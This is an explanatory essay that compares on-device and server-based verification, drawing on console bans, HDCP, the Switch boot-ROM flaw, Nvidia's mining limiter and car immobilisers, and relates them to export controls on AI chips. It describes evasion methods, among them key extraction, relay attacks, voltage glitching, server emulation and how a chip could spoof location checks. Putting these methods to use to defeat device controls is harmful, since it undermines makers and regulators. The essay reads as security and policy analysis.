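# Online verification compared with local hardware checks: consoles, software activation, phones and AI chips

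## What a local check and a remote check do

Companies that make consoles, phones, software and computer chips often restrict how their products can be used. A games console may run only software that its maker has approved, and a stolen phone may be locked so that the thief can't use it. In a local check, the device enforces the restriction without contacting a server. In a remote check, the device sends a message to a server, which decides what to allow. Many products combine the two.

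Owners, hobbyists and thieves have spent decades trying to get round both kinds of check, and their results now bear on how to control AI chips after export. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that exporters and officials had no reliable way to learn who held a chip once it had gone abroad. It recommended work on chips that would answer signals from a server or need a renewed licence to keep running. Much of the technology is already in use. The iPhone blocks unauthorised apps in hardware, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to catch cheats.

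### A check that the device makes alone

Most modern local checks use a digital signature. The maker creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign software. The public key can test a signature but cannot produce one, and the maker stores it in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. When the device starts, its first code computes a short fingerprint of the next piece of software, tests the maker's signature on that fingerprint, and runs the software only if the test succeeds. That piece then tests the one after it. Apple calls this secure boot and describes it as a chain of trust that begins in silicon.

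If a test fails, the device does not run the software, though some checks have milder penalties. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Protocols* describes printers that test toner cartridges and, if a cartridge is not genuine, either stop or quietly drop from 1200 dots per inch to 300.

An evader who opens the device finds only the public key, which is useless for signing. He instead attacks the code that makes the comparison, the memory that holds the key, or the moment when the chip acts on the result. He owns the machine and can restart it as often as he likes, which security researchers call the man-at-the-end setting. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) lists some of the defences that software makers add, including code that halts the program when someone attaches a debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program) and instructions rewritten in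 a private format that only a built-in interpreter can read. These defences delay the evader. A local check also stays the same after sale unless the owner installs an update, and the company does not see failed attempts.

### A check that a server makes

A server has to establish which device it is dealing with, and a serial number is not enough because it can be recorded and replayed. Garage and car remotes up to the mid-1990s broadcast only a serial number. Anderson recounts that from about 1995, thieves bought "grabbers" that recorded the code and played it back once the owner had left. Manufacturers doubled the code from 16 bits to 32 and advertised over four billion combinations, but the grabbers worked as well as before because each car still had only one or two codes.

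Challenge and response removes that weakness. Each device holds a device identity key, a secret that it uses to prove which device is answering. The verifier, meaning the party or server that judges the device, sends a fresh random number. The device computes an answer from the number and the key, and the verifier tests it. The key itself never travels. Car immobilisers work this way, with the engine controller as the verifier. In Anderson's notation E is the engine controller, T the chip in the car key, N the random number and K the secret that both hold:

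E → T: N
T → E: T, {T, N}K

The chip uses K to encrypt the contents of the braces. A thief who records the exchange cannot reuse the answer, because the car will not send the same number again.

That protection depends on the number being new and unpredictable. If the verifier repeated its numbers, an evader could store one genuine answer and reuse it. If the evader could predict the numbers, an hour with an approved device would be enough to collect the answers in advance. An early prepayment electricity meter in South Africa was vulnerable to reuse because it checked only that each code differed from the last one entered. A customer could buy two cheap codes and alternate between them forever.

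Attestation adds a description of the device to the answer. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the internet's standards body, sets out the common vocabulary. In its example, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program then measures the operating system's core. This resembles secure boot, except that each stage records a measurement, whereas secure boot refuses to continue if a check fails. The device signs the measurements together with the verifier's random number, and the verifier compares them with known good values. The verifier accepts the signature because the manufacturer has certified the matching public key, and the private key exists only inside that device's chip.

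The signature shows that the device signed after the verifier produced the number, but the device may have taken the measurements much earlier, at start-up, and its state can change just after it signs. Anyone who obtains the private key, from the chip or from the factory that installed it, can also sign false statements.

Individual keys also make revocation practical, because the verifier can stop accepting one key, device or token without affecting the others. If a million devices shared one key and someone copied it, the key's owner would have to either tolerate the clones or cut off every honest customer.

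### What the server does with the answer

Some servers withhold their own service. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state. Similarly, a network operator that bans a console refuses to serve it. In both cases, the device can still do everything it could do on its own.

Other servers issue a token, a signed permission that the device then checks locally. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how this works on its phones. A phone about to install a new operating system sends Apple's server measurements of each part of the software, a random number and its chip's unique identifier. The server checks the measurements against its list of permitted versions, adds the chip identifier and signs the result. At every start, the phone checks that signature against its own software and identifier. An owner therefore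 cannot transfer a permission to another phone, and Apple can retire an old version by no longer signing it. Under offline licensing, a similar proposal for AI chips, a chip would run only while it holds an unused signed licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that carry a rising serial number to prevent reuse and the chip's identifier to prevent sharing. In both cases the device makes the final check locally, so the weaknesses of local checks remain.

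A server can also perform part of the product itself, and the protection this gives depends on how much of that part reaches the device. Birkholz and colleagues mention manufacturers who release a machine-learning model, or the key to it, only after attestation. After the release, only the device's local protection guards the model. *SIP Shaker* (2019) reviews a scheme that moves a program's sensitive code to a server, which delivers it in pieces on request and needs a constant connection. An evader can try to collect the pieces. To counter this, *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype whose server keeps sending altered versions of the code, so that the program changes while someone is studying it. If the server instead does the computing and returns only results, the evader has no code or model to collect.

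Finally, a server may only observe and report. Companies use attestation to keep inventories and audit records of the machines on their networks. Ping-based location verification, which CNAS and others propose for AI chips, also works this way. A server times a chip's signed reply and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. The check changes nothing on the chip, and any consequence depends on what a regulator or seller does with the record.

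### When no answer comes

A device that cannot reach its server fails open if it keeps working and fails closed if it stops. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of security weaknesses, describes failing open as a flaw that typically arises because designers want a product to "fail functional" and keep support costs down.

Web browsers used to ask the issuer of a website's certificate, which proves the site's identity, whether the certificate had been revoked. If they got no reply, they ignored the check. Adam Langley of Google explained why in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on his blog ImperialViolet. Airport and hotel networks often block everything until the visitor logs in, and an outage at the issuer would otherwise have made working websites inaccessible. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can usually block the revocation check too, so Langley compared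 the arrangement to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome replaced the check with a list of revoked certificates that Google pushed to browsers. An attacker could also block the list, but would have to keep blocking it from the day of the revocation, not just during the attack.

If a device fails open, meaning it keeps working when it can't reach the server, unplugging the cable defeats the check. If it fails closed, meaning it stops working, unplugging the cable gains the evader nothing, but honest owners also lose use of the device whenever the server is down or the network is out of reach. O'Gara and colleagues note that well-secured data centres may deliberately cut themselves off from outside networks. The usual compromise is a token with an expiry date, which lets the device work offline until that date. A shorter term brings the design closer to failing closed. Products also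 mix the two approaches. An iPhone keeps running its installed system without contacting Apple, but it must contact Apple to change to another version.

When a device that fails closed cannot reach the server, it has to stop itself, so it relies on a local check. An evader who can alter the device's software can remove that check. The remote check therefore works only while the local check is intact, unless the server supplies something the device needs to function.

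### Three ways round a remote check

The simplest way to evade a remote check is to stay offline. This works completely if the design fails open, meaning that it allows use when it cannot reach the server. With other designs, the evader loses whatever the server would have supplied.

An evader can also run a substitute server that gives the device the answers it expects, which is called server emulation. If the device checks a signature on each answer, the evader must either steal the real server's private key or change the device to accept a different key, which means breaking a local check. The evader may also try to reuse saved copies of genuine answers. Apple's phones include a random number in each request partly to prevent this, because an old reply will not match a new request.

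The remaining way to evade a check is to pose as an approved device. An evader may extract a device's identity key and load it onto another device. O'Gara and colleagues describe this for AI chips, where a second chip holding the copied key could sit in a permitted country and respond to location checks in place of the first. The evader may instead leave the key where it is and relay the check's challenges to it. Thieves do this with cars that unlock when the owner walks up, using one radio device near the front door and another beside the car to make a key inside the house seem close. Car thefts in Britain rose 56 per cent in 2017, though Anderson cautions that about half of the high-value thefts seem to have used a different method, a kit plugged into the car's diagnostic port. Including a fresh random number in each challenge doesn't prevent relaying, because the genuine key produces the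 response. Anderson compares this to an example from the mathematician John Conway, in which anyone can draw against a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two of them at once and passing the moves between them.

A correct reply within 20 milliseconds means that some holder of the key is within about 2,000 miles, because light cannot make a longer round trip in that time. The reply does not identify which machine holds the key.

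How far each route gets depends on what the server was doing.

| What the server does | Evader stays offline | Evader emulates the server | Evader poses as an approved device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds its own service | Keeps the device, loses the service | Gets only what the substitute offers | Gets the service until revocation |
| Issues a token | Succeeds if the device fails open or the token never expires | Succeeds only if the device accepts a forged or reused token | Gets a genuine token, though it may fit only the approved device |
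| Performs part of the product | Loses that part | Has to rebuild that part | Gets that part until revocation |
| Observes and reports | Leaves a gap in the record | Gains nothing, since the real verifier still receives no report | Puts a false entry in the record |

### What it means for a check to hold

People who say that a protection "lasted five years" may have quite different things in mind. Three measures keep them apart.

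One measure of a check's strength is the time from the day a device goes on sale to its first public break, when somebody openly shows a way to defeat the check on at least one unit. Several dates can be defensible for the same break, as with Megamos Crypto, an immobiliser chip used by Volkswagen and other makers. Locksmiths' tools containing its secret cipher were on the market from 2008. Researchers from Birmingham and Nijmegen reverse-engineered the tools, cracked the cipher and planned to present the work in 2013, but Volkswagen won an injunction in the High Court in London and the parties took two years to settle. The measure also leaves out breaks that the finder keeps secret, and it makes a device that nobody cared to attack look strong.

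Another measure is the time until unapproved users get the protected good at scale, whether the good is copied games, working stolen phones or computing power. This may happen within a week of a public break or never, and the timing depends heavily on how the keys are arranged. In a typical parking-garage system, each subscriber's token has its own key, so a thief who drills into one can copy only that one. Volkswagen's group instead relied on global master keys across millions of cars, and researchers found such keys in 23 of its models up to 2016. Anderson calls the result "break-once-run-anywhere".

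The last measure is what the evader must give up, which is not counted in time. The owner of a modified console may keep every game but lose online play. Someone who blocks updates to keep an old permission alive also misses the security fixes. Someone who relays answers from an approved device must keep that device available for as long as the deception lasts. A check that anyone can evade on the first day may still deter evasion if most people who want the protected good also want what they would lose.

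## Locks that never contact a server

Whether a server adds anything to a lock depends on how well locks work without one. Four local checks give a fair range of cases: the encryption on high-definition video cables, the Nintendo Switch, a limiter that Nvidia put on its graphics cards to deter cryptocurrency miners, and the Xbox One. All four have been broken, one within weeks of its launch and another after more than a decade. The security writer Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, doubted that anyone can build a hack-proof computer, "especially when the system is physically in the hands of the hackers". The outcomes fit his view, but the cases differ a good deal in how long the lock lasted, what failed, and what the maker could do next.

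### One secret behind every video cable

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, protects video on the cable between a disc player and a television. According to *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, HDCP encrypts the picture so that nobody can record it off the wire, and lets each end check that the other is a licensed device.

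The keys of all licensed devices came from a single secret table. 38C3's *The master key* (2024), the abstract of a talk at a hackers' congress, describes it as a grid of 40 by 40 numbers, each 56 binary digits long. Every device has a public number made up of twenty ones and twenty zeroes. A player's private key is the sum of the twenty rows that its ones pick out, and a television's is the sum of twenty columns. When the two connect, they swap public numbers, and each adds up the entries of its own private key that the other's number selects. Write M for the table, and p and t for the public numbers of the player and the television, each as a column of zeroes and ones. Then the player computes the left side of this equation and the television the right:

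(pᵀM)t = pᵀ(Mt), modulo 2⁵⁶

The totals match because adding the rows first gives the same result as adding the columns first. Any two licensed devices can therefore compute the same number without any earlier contact, and an unlicensed device gets the wrong total.

The same arithmetic makes the system weak, because each private key is a set of plain sums over the table. Anyone who collects keys from about forty devices can solve for the table much like a set of simultaneous equations. According to Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), analysts had found flaws in the design as early as 2001. In September 2010 somebody posted the table online. The 38C3 speakers say they were responsible and worked it out from public sources and some cheap hardware. Intel tested the numbers and confirmed them, and TechSpot quoted an Intel spokesman as saying, "We can use it to generate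 valid device keys".

Revoking individual keys could not fix this, because anyone with the table can make new ones. Intel instead relied on several hundred licensees continuing to use the system, and on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against circumvention devices. Exploiting the leak also required custom hardware, according to a report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), whereas the earlier crack of DVD protection could run as software. The likely threat was therefore black-market circuit boards rather than a free download. The technical remedy was a new version of HDCP built on standard encryption, which only new equipment could use. Two years after the leak, *Cryptography Engineering* told readers that they probably still had version 1 running in their televisions.

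Sony lost a similarly far-reaching secret that December, the private key it used to sign PlayStation 3 software. Each signature needed a new random number, but Sony had used the same number every time. Any two signatures therefore gave two equations that could be solved for two unknowns, the repeated number and the private key. Prado notes in *Breaking the console*, a history of console security, that Sony could not easily revoke the key because the consoles' start-up checks relied on it. After George Hotz published it, anyone could sign software that those consoles would treat as Sony's.

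### A flaw in code that nobody can rewrite

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. Like Apple's phones, the Switch begins its secure boot in a boot ROM, which is code fixed permanently in the chip at the factory. The Tegra X1's boot ROM includes a recovery mode that lets a technician revive a dead unit by loading software over a USB cable. This mode is supposed to run only signed software.

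NIST's *CVE-2018-6242*, the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as a buffer overflow. The recovery code copied an incoming message into memory without checking that it fit the space reserved for it. A message that was too long overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address that told the processor which code to run next. The processor then ran the attacker's code before checking any signature. The attacker needs physical access to the console and must be able to restart it in recovery mode.

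Several people found the flaw independently. Kate Temkin of ReSwitched, a group that documents the console, called her version Fusée Gelée. Another group, fail0verflow, published its version as *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*. Fail0verflow had given Google ninety days' notice because Android devices also use Tegra chips. That period was due to end on 25 April 2018, but somebody else leaked the flaw two days earlier, after the lock had lasted about thirteen months.

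According to fail0verflow, every Switch then in existence was vulnerable "forever", because only the factory can change a boot ROM. The attack exposes the chip's secret keys. An owner has to repeat it every time the console starts, but it leaves the internal storage unchanged, so fail0verflow called it "completely undetectable to existing software". An owner could alternate between Linux and Nintendo's own system. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) cautioned that this access does not immediately lead to copied games, though it lets hackers study the software that protects them. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) also lists Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield media box, which contain the same chip.

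Nintendo and Nvidia corrected consoles that they had not yet sold. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail* describes how the factory writes small corrections into one-time fuses on the chip, then blows the fuse that would allow any further change. Blowing that fuse keeps attackers from rewriting the corrections, but it also kept Nintendo from sending them to consoles already in people's homes. Nintendo later moved to a revised chip. Some of the corrected consoles reportedly still shipped with version 4.0.1 of the system software, which had a separate hole that Nintendo had largely closed in version 5.0.0. HotHardware concluded that hobbyists would do best with a used console, and that anyone buying a new one should avoid updating it.

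### A limiter that had to recognise mining

In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards faster than makers could supply them. Miners earned Ethereum coins by making vast numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 3060 on 25 February 2021 with a limit on that rate. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver (the software a computer uses to operate it) detects particular attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cuts the hash rate by around 50 per cent.

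The limiter had to slow miners without slowing games. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, explained that this was feasible because Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of reading memory at random places, and the memory limits its speed. Games and most other computing do not use memory this way. Nvidia also claimed that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the limiter, in a statement that appears in *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

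Within three weeks, Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a test driver, version 470.05, without the complete throttling code. The card checks that its driver carries Nvidia's signature, and this one did, so an RTX 3060 would mine at full speed with it. Nvidia withdrew the download, but copies were already circulating. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux, and because other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

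In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping revised cards, most of them labelled Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. Their firmware required a minimum driver version, which ruled out older drivers that had no limiter. Nvidia also extended the limit to three faster models, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. People who had bought those models since late 2020 kept cards without the limit.

Outsiders then weakened the limiter in stages. On 15 August 2021 a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised the rate on LHR cards from 50 per cent of normal to between 68 and 70 per cent. Liu calculated in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that an RTX 3060 Ti could now make up to 41 million guesses a second, compared with about 60 million without the limiter and about 30 million with it. The program ran on Nvidia's latest drivers. Its developers had apparently found a way of mining that triggered less of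 the penalty, without altering the signed driver or the handshake. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30 per cent to mine a second currency at the same time.

The mining company NiceHash announced the first complete bypass on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). In a test reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, it raised an RTX 3080 Ti's rate from 77 million guesses a second to between 108 and 110 million. Two newer cards with a third version of the limiter took a little longer to unlock. Twelve days after its first announcement, NiceHash said it had recovered 90 per cent of their performance, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

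The limiter halved the Ethereum mining rate of cards released in May 2021 for less than three months, then cut it by about a third for almost nine more. That is a poor result for a lock but a more respectable one for a deterrent, because mining was becoming less profitable during that time. By May 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself. Ethereum stopped relying on graphics cards on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia dropped the limiter from its drivers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted this as an attempt to clear old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found that unlikely, since mining was no longer profitable even at the higher rate. Hash rates also don't show how many cards the limiter steered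 towards gamers, which was Nvidia's stated aim.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM for about twelve years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes a separate security processor that starts first and holds back the rest of the console until it has finished its checks. The processor's boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft reviewed heavily. The processor checks two kinds of signature, isolates parts of memory from each other, and has no working debugging ports. It also inserts random delays, which make the timing of each step hard for an outsider to predict.

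Those delays are meant to counter a known kind of attack. In 2011 two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, broke the security of the previous console, the Xbox 360, with a precisely timed electrical reset that made the processor skip a comparison. No software update could prevent the attack, and Microsoft dealt with it only in later hardware.

Markus Gaasedelen presented a similar attack on the Xbox One, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in 2026. The reset trick no longer worked, so he briefly collapsed the processor's supply voltage, which can make a chip execute an instruction incorrectly. One collapse makes the processor skip the loop that sets up memory protection. Another disrupts a copy operation so that the processor jumps to data the attacker supplied. Each succeeds roughly once in a hundred tries, so both succeed together about once in 10,000 restarts. Finding the right timing took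 millions more. When the attack works, the attacker gains control before the console has checked any signature, and can decrypt its firmware and games. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relayed Gaasedelen's view that Microsoft cannot patch the weakness because it is in the silicon.

Prado records public work from 2024 that exploited the kernel, or core, of SystemOS, the part of the console's software that runs its menus and apps. The attack worked on both the Xbox One and its successor, so some coverage was wrong to give the impression that nobody had got into the console before 2026. The lock's outer layers held for a little over ten years and its foundation for about twelve. Bliss also works only on early hardware, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) judged it impractical for widespread use.

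It is less clear why the lock lasted. The obvious explanation is good engineering. Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, described in detail in a 2019 talk what his team had changed since the earlier consoles, and Pure Xbox (2026) credits that work with the long delay. Another explanation is that fewer people had a reason to attack. In the Hacker News discussion of *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, one commenter noted that anyone could register for development and legitimately run home-made programs on the console, and another that it had few exclusive games. These forum comments are weak evidence, and TweakTown reports numerous failed attempts, so people were certainly trying. The PlayStation 4 came out in the same year, and Prado knows of no widely documented public break of its hardware foundation either, but hackers got in through flaws in its web browser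 and networking code. This suggests that strong start-up checks were achievable by 2013, and that the Xbox One stood out because the software above them also held.

### What the maker could still do

| Lock | Launch | First public break | What failed | Remaining options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP version 1 | Design known by 2001 | September 2010 | One secret table behind all device keys | Legal action; a new version for new equipment |
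| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Boot ROM in the main chip | Corrected chips in new consoles |
| Nvidia's limiter | February 2021 | March 2021, through Nvidia's own driver; August 2021, by outsiders | A signed driver without the full limiter; then the detection of mining | New firmware on new cards; new drivers for owners who install them |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 2024 (operating system); 2026 (boot ROM) | Kernel software; then the processor's behaviour when its voltage drops | Updates for the kernel; for the boot ROM, only newer hardware |

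None of these locks reports a break to its maker. The maker may learn from researchers or the press that a method exists, but not which devices people have used it on. A television that accepts a forged HDCP key doesn't report it, and a graphics card with the leaked driver sends Nvidia no message. The maker therefore cannot single out the altered units and has to fix every unit or none.

A break in a local check also lasts, because the check changes only when the owner installs an update, and a boot ROM cannot be updated. Updates do work when the flaw is in replaceable software. Sony used them to close many of the published routes into the PlayStation 4, and Microsoft ended one early attack on the Xbox 360 with an update that stopped the console from going back to an old, vulnerable kernel. But the owners the maker most wants to reach have the least reason to install updates. Tom's Hardware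 noted that owners of most graphics cards with a mining limit could keep their full mining speed by staying on their current drivers. A card used only for mining doesn't need newer ones.

Console owners usually want online services from the maker as well as the hardware. Nintendo could not repair the Switches it had already sold, but Engadget noted that the company might be able to detect hacked ones and shut them out of online play.

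## Console bans on Xbox Live and later networks

Microsoft was banning modified consoles from online play long before the Switch's flaw became public, first the original Xbox and, from 2007, the Xbox 360. The Xbox 360, released in the United States on 22 November 2005, allows a direct comparison of local and online checks because it had both. The console checked software and discs itself, and Microsoft's servers checked the console when its owner connected to Xbox Live, the company's online gaming service.

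### How hackers got past the console's own checks

A small program called the hypervisor controlled the Xbox 360's processor and ran only software signed by Microsoft. The disc drive separately checked whether a game disc was an original. According to *Xbox 360*, a long study of the console's design, Microsoft pressed deliberate faults into each disc, and the drive had to find them. Ordinary DVD burners don't reproduce such faults. A copied game still had a valid signature, so the hypervisor would run it if the drive accepted the disc.

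Microsoft bought its drives from several manufacturers, who adapted their own firmware, and the early versions had no encryption. In May 2006, six months after launch, a hacker called commodore4eva released replacement firmware for one make of drive. It read the disc's identifying data from where the copier had put it and reported the disc as genuine. Owners had to open the console and connect the drive to a computer to install the firmware, but copied games then ran normally. Homemade software still didn't run, because nobody outside Microsoft could sign it.

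The hypervisor was much harder to break. Steil and Domke (2007), in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, thought the Xbox 360 probably had the most sophisticated security of any console so far, though hackers had already got Linux running on it. The hackers used a bug that arrived with an update in about October 2006. When a game asked the hypervisor for a service, it sent a number. The hypervisor checked only the lower half of that number but then used all of it, so a carefully chosen number could send the processor to code the attacker had placed in memory. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, on icode4.coffee, suggests that the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, may have introduced the mistake. An anonymous hacker published the attack in February 2007, after Microsoft had fixed the bug in January.

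After that, hackers mostly looked for ways to put a console back on the vulnerable version. To prevent this, Microsoft had made each major update blow tiny one-time fuses in the processor, and the console would not start if its software was older than the version the fuses recorded. Hackers found a way around the fuses in August 2007, which Microsoft closed in early 2008. They published another in November 2009, about three months after Microsoft had shipped an update to block it.

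These fixes to the local checks reached consoles because Xbox Live required the latest software. Owners who refused an update lost online play, so the remote check gave them a reason to accept the fixes.

That stopped helping in August 2011, when GliGli published the electrical reset attack described earlier. It worked on consoles with any software version, although the owner had to solder a small board inside, and the board might need to restart the console several times before the attack succeeded. A break that needs no extra hardware, described in icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, did not appear until nearly twenty years after launch.

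### How Xbox Live recognised a modified console

According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, the Xbox Live terms of service gave Microsoft the right to send software to a connected console to detect modifications. The console's hypervisor could load small pieces of code signed by Microsoft, which allowed the company to deliver anti-cheat code through Xbox Live, according to icode4.coffee. Microsoft could therefore write a new check after studying the latest modification.

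A server can also compare consoles with each other, and the clearest evidence involves hard drives. Microsoft charged $99 for a 20-gigabyte drive at launch, when an 80-gigabyte computer drive cost $57. Every genuine drive held a signed block of data that included its serial number and model, and the console refused a drive that did not match its block. *How the Xbox 360 knows if your hard-drive is genuine* (Eaton, 2023) describes how owners evaded this check by downloading the block from somebody else's genuine drive and altering a cheap drive to report the same details. The console accepted the altered drive because the signature was real.

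But the console also periodically sent details from the block to Microsoft as part of its answer to a security challenge. Eaton concludes that Microsoft would have seen tens of thousands of consoles reporting the same supposedly unique drive, a duplication that no single console could detect. Eaton found no evidence that Microsoft ever banned anyone for using a copied identity, so the company either did not look or did not think a cheap hard drive was worth a ban.

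It is less clear how Microsoft recognised modified disc drives in the early years. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing*, on the bans of November 2008, reported that nobody outside the company had worked out the method. Some players claimed that Microsoft caught them even though they had unplugged the network cable before starting a copied game. Readers commenting on Hackaday's *Banned Xbox 360s boon or bust* (2009) suggested that modified firmware responded to the console some microseconds late, and that the console stored those times and uploaded them at the next connection. This would explain how Microsoft could detect copied games played offline, but both accounts came from players and hackers, and Microsoft did not confirm them.

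Microsoft introduced a system called AP2.5 in November 2010. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus*, new games checked the disc as they started. For the most popular online titles, such as *Call of Duty: Black Ops*, Xbox Live also regularly sent consoles new tests of whether the disc was an original. A console whose drive gave the wrong response typically went on a list for banning.

Hackers beat the start-up check with another version of the drive firmware. They passed the downloaded tests by putting the correct answers into new copies of the games. The answers evidently depended on the disc, not the console, so one person with an original disc could collect them for everyone else.

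### The bans of 2007 to 2009

The first Xbox 360 bans became public on 18 May 2007, according to Jenkins (2007). Microsoft banned the console but not the owner's account, Bramwell reported in *Microsoft bans modded 360s from Xbox Live*. Owners saw an error code when they connected from a banned console, but could still sign in from an unmodified one. The bans also affected users of newer firmware that hackers had designed to be harder to detect, according to TechPowerUp's *Microsoft Starts Banning Modded Xbox 360s on LIVE* (2007).

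Another wave of bans followed in November 2008, and the best-known came in November 2009, around the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. MCV's *Xbox pirate ban hits headlines* cited a *Guardian* report that Microsoft carried out a wave of bans every November.

Press reports put the number of consoles banned in 2009 at between 600,000 and one million, but neither figure came from Microsoft. Kotaku traced the higher one to a single publication, InformationWeek. Microsoft said only that it had acted against "a small percentage" of consoles, and gave Xbox Live's membership as more than 20 million. Alexander (2009) reported in *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans* that when VentureBeat asked about the higher figure, Xbox Live's general manager, Mark Whitten, answered, "It wasn't a million people."

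The lower figure was an estimate circulating online. The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) calculated that it would be 3 per cent of members and found it reasonable, but could not establish whether the bans took days or years. The percentage is rough because it compares consoles with accounts, and several accounts can share a console. The total was probably in the hundreds of thousands, though the only independent sign of its size is the number of banned consoles that appeared for sale.

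### What a banned console kept and lost

A banned Xbox 360 could still play games offline, including copied ones, according to Game Developer (2009). It lost all Xbox Live services, such as online matches. The owner could keep using the same account on another console, according to The Escapist's *Microsoft “Unapologetic” For Sweeping Xbox Live Bans*.

The 2009 bans may have done more than cut consoles off from Xbox Live. Digital Trends' *Potential Fix for Banned Xbox 360s* quoted unnamed sources who said that banned consoles could no longer install games on the hard drive or play media from a Windows computer, and that saved games became corrupted. Some Hackaday readers made similar complaints. If these reports were right, Microsoft was also using the connection to change the console itself.

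Many owners sold their banned consoles. *Banned Xbox 360 Consoles Find Home on eBay, Craigslist* (Eddy, 2009) reported hundreds for sale on 12 November. Bids on eBay started as low as $10, and sellers asked about $70 for an immediate sale. Some advertisements recommended a banned console for young children or for adults who had no interest in playing online. That was fair if the seller disclosed the ban, but a buyer could not detect a ban by looking at the console. Microsoft's Larry Hryb warned that anyone who bought a banned console would be unable to connect to Xbox Live, so a dishonest seller could pass the penalty on to someone who had modified nothing.

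Abington IP, an American law firm, looked for banned owners to join a class action. It complained that Microsoft had waited to ban people until they had bought the big releases *Modern Warfare 2* and *Halo 3: ODST*. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live*, a law review post, doubted that the firm could win and questioned how many people would admit to modifying a console for a few dollars.

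### When Microsoft banned the wrong consoles

In 2007 several people claimed on the official Xbox Live blog that Microsoft had banned consoles they had never modified, according to techpartner.news' *Microsoft bans modded Xbox 360s from Live*. Those claims are impossible to check, but in September 2011 Microsoft admitted banning unmodified consoles. In *A Guest Post from Stepto Regarding Console Suspensions*, Toulouse, the head of enforcement for Xbox Live, blamed faulty software that ran between 29 August and 9 September. He called the affected group "a handful" and a very small percentage but gave no number. Microsoft lifted the bans, stopped using the software, and gave each affected owner a three-month subscription and 1,600 points to spend in its online shop.

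GamesIndustry.biz reported that support staff had told some of these owners to buy a new console, and that Microsoft corrected the error only after a campaign helped by the BBC consumer programme *Watchdog*. Microsoft held the evidence, and its terms gave it complete discretion over the service. Owners could insist that their consoles were unmodified but had no practical way to show it.

Using a server also made the mistake easier to undo. Because the server had identified each console, Microsoft knew which ones it had wrongly banned and could restore them without anyone sending a console back. A local check that wrongly refused a genuine disc would have needed an update on every machine.

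### Ways round a ban

Staying offline was the simplest evasion, but its drawbacks grew over time. GameWatcher's *New anti piracy measures for Xbox 360 sneaked in with Kinect* (2010) pointed out that an owner who avoided AP2.5 by never connecting would also miss future games that required the newer system software.

Other owners tried to connect without revealing the modification. This had been easy on the original Xbox, where hackers fitted a switch to turn the modification off before the console went online. The Xbox 360's altered drive firmware stayed in place all the time, so the firmware's developers tried to make it resemble the original. After the 2009 bans, commodore4eva (also known as c4eva) worked on iXtreme LT, for "Light Touch", a version that changed the factory firmware as little as possible. Owners found it hard to tell whether such changes were enough. One Hackaday reader,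 banned for the second time in about a year despite checking his copies carefully, could not tell whether he had made a mistake or Microsoft had added a new test.

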